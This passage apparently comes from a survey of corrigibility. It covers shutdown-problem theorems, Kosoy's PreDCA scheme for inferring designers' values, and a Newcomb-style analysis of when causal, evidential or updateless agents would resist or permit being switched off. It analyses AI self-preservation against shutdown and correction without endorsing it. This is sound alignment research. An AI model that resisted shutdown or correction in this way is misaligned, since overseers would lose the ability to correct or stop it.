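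Results about shutdown suggest that an ordinary utility function is unsuitable for a corrigible agent. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something they value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reports that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class. It proposes several rewards in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the rewards for safety. This might make an agent obey a shutdown command, but the programmers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

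People who favour learning preferences can reply that nobody wants an agent that always defers either. If it knew its programmers were about to make a terrible mistake, they would want it to warn them, and perhaps to refuse. But this justifies trusting an agent's judgement only once there is good evidence that its goals are right, and people want an off switch for the period before they have that evidence.

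### Finding the designers

The off-switch game labels one player as the human, but an embedded agent has to find its designers among the people, animals and machines in its world. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy proposed a method for this, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). It uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent can infer which programs the universe is running.

1. **Detection:** the AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing. An agent is a precursor if the AI's program would not have run had that agent followed some other policy.
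2. **Classification:** the AI decides which precursors are its users.
3. **Assistance:** the AI infers what the users valued and tries to achieve it.

A programmer who could have decided not to start the AI is a precursor, but someone born a year later is not.

The AI infers a person's values by comparing their behaviour with random policies. For each utility function U, let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, and let r be the probability that a random policy scores at least as high on U as the person's policy. U gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K) / r. This favours simple goals that the person pursued unusually well.

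Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain.

| Possible goal | K | r | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying dry | 100 | 2^(−150) | 2^50 |
| Nothing matters | 5 | 1 | 2^(−5) |
| Making exactly the movements the person made | 320 | 2^(−300) | 2^(−20) |

The second goal is simple, but every policy achieves it equally well. The third fits the behaviour perfectly but takes too many bits to describe. The numbers are only illustrative, since no program can compute K in general.

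PreDCA is meant to infer what the users valued before the AI started running. The AI would then gain nothing by persuading them to want something easier to achieve, since that would not change its goal.

The classification step is a serious weakness. The programmer's grandparents could also have prevented the AI from existing, and so could a cleaner who could cut the power. The AI needs a rule that excludes them, and a slightly different rule might give it a different goal. The AI might also come to believe it is running in a simulation, in which case its precursors would include whoever built the simulation. Physicalism removes some of the advantage that simulation hypotheses have under AIXI's prior, but it doesn't rule them out.

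An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour can infer the wrong ones. If a gambler always overestimates the chance of winning, a utility function that values losing money at roulette may fit the gambler's behaviour better than one that values money. The AI will prefer the function that values money only if the other takes enough extra bits to describe. Because of the monotonicity principle, an AI that used the original version of physicalism would also misunderstand people who want to prevent a simulation of someone in pain.

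PreDCA also offers no protection against fully updated deference. It is meant to give the AI the right goal from the start, so that nobody has to correct it. If Kosoy's definition of a user or the formula for inferring values is wrong, the AI has no reason to let people fix the mistake.

### Designers who predict the agent's choice

Designers who examine an agent's code before running it are in the same position as Omega in Newcomb's problem. Suppose they will build an agent only if they predict that it will let them switch it off after a year. The agent values running for a year at 900, resisting and running for longer at 1,000, and never existing at 0. The designers predict correctly 99% of the time.

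An agent that follows causal decision theory resists. By the time it chooses, the designers have already built it, and nothing it does can change their prediction, so it only compares the 1,000 it gets from resisting with the 900 it gets from not resisting. The designers usually foresee that it will resist, so they build only one in a hundred agents of this kind, and the average value is 10.

Evidential decision theory gives the same result here, although it recommends taking one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the closed box. Here the agent already knows that the designers predicted it would cooperate, because otherwise it wouldn't exist. Resisting gives it no further evidence about their prediction, so the agent also compares 1,000 with 900.

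An updateless agent evaluates each policy as if it didn't yet know whether it exists, so it takes into account the chance that its designers build it. They build it 99% of the time if its policy is to let them switch it off, which gives that policy an expected value of 0.99 × 900 = 891. If its policy is to resist, they build it only 1% of the time, and the expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The agent therefore chooses to let them switch it off.

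A causal agent would also cooperate if it thought it might be a simulation the designers were using to make their prediction. Suppose it assigns probability s to being the simulation and cares about what happens to the real agent. Cooperating gains at least 900 if it is the simulation and loses 100 if it is the real agent, so it cooperates if s is above 1/10.

The updateless agent's cooperation depends on the prior its designers gave it. If they gave it a prior in which it was certain to exist, it would compare 900 with 1,000 and resist. The cooperative agent would also accept a malicious designer's terms if it preferred existing on those terms to not existing.

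The designers must also be able to predict this choice. If their predictions are right with probability a, the updateless agent cooperates when 900 × a is more than 1,000 × (1 − a), so a must be above 10/19, or about 53%. The designers don't have to foresee everything the agent will do, which would violate the Vingean principle. But if the agent is so much more capable than they are that they can predict its choice no better than chance, it resists, because cooperating is worth 450 and resisting is worth 500.
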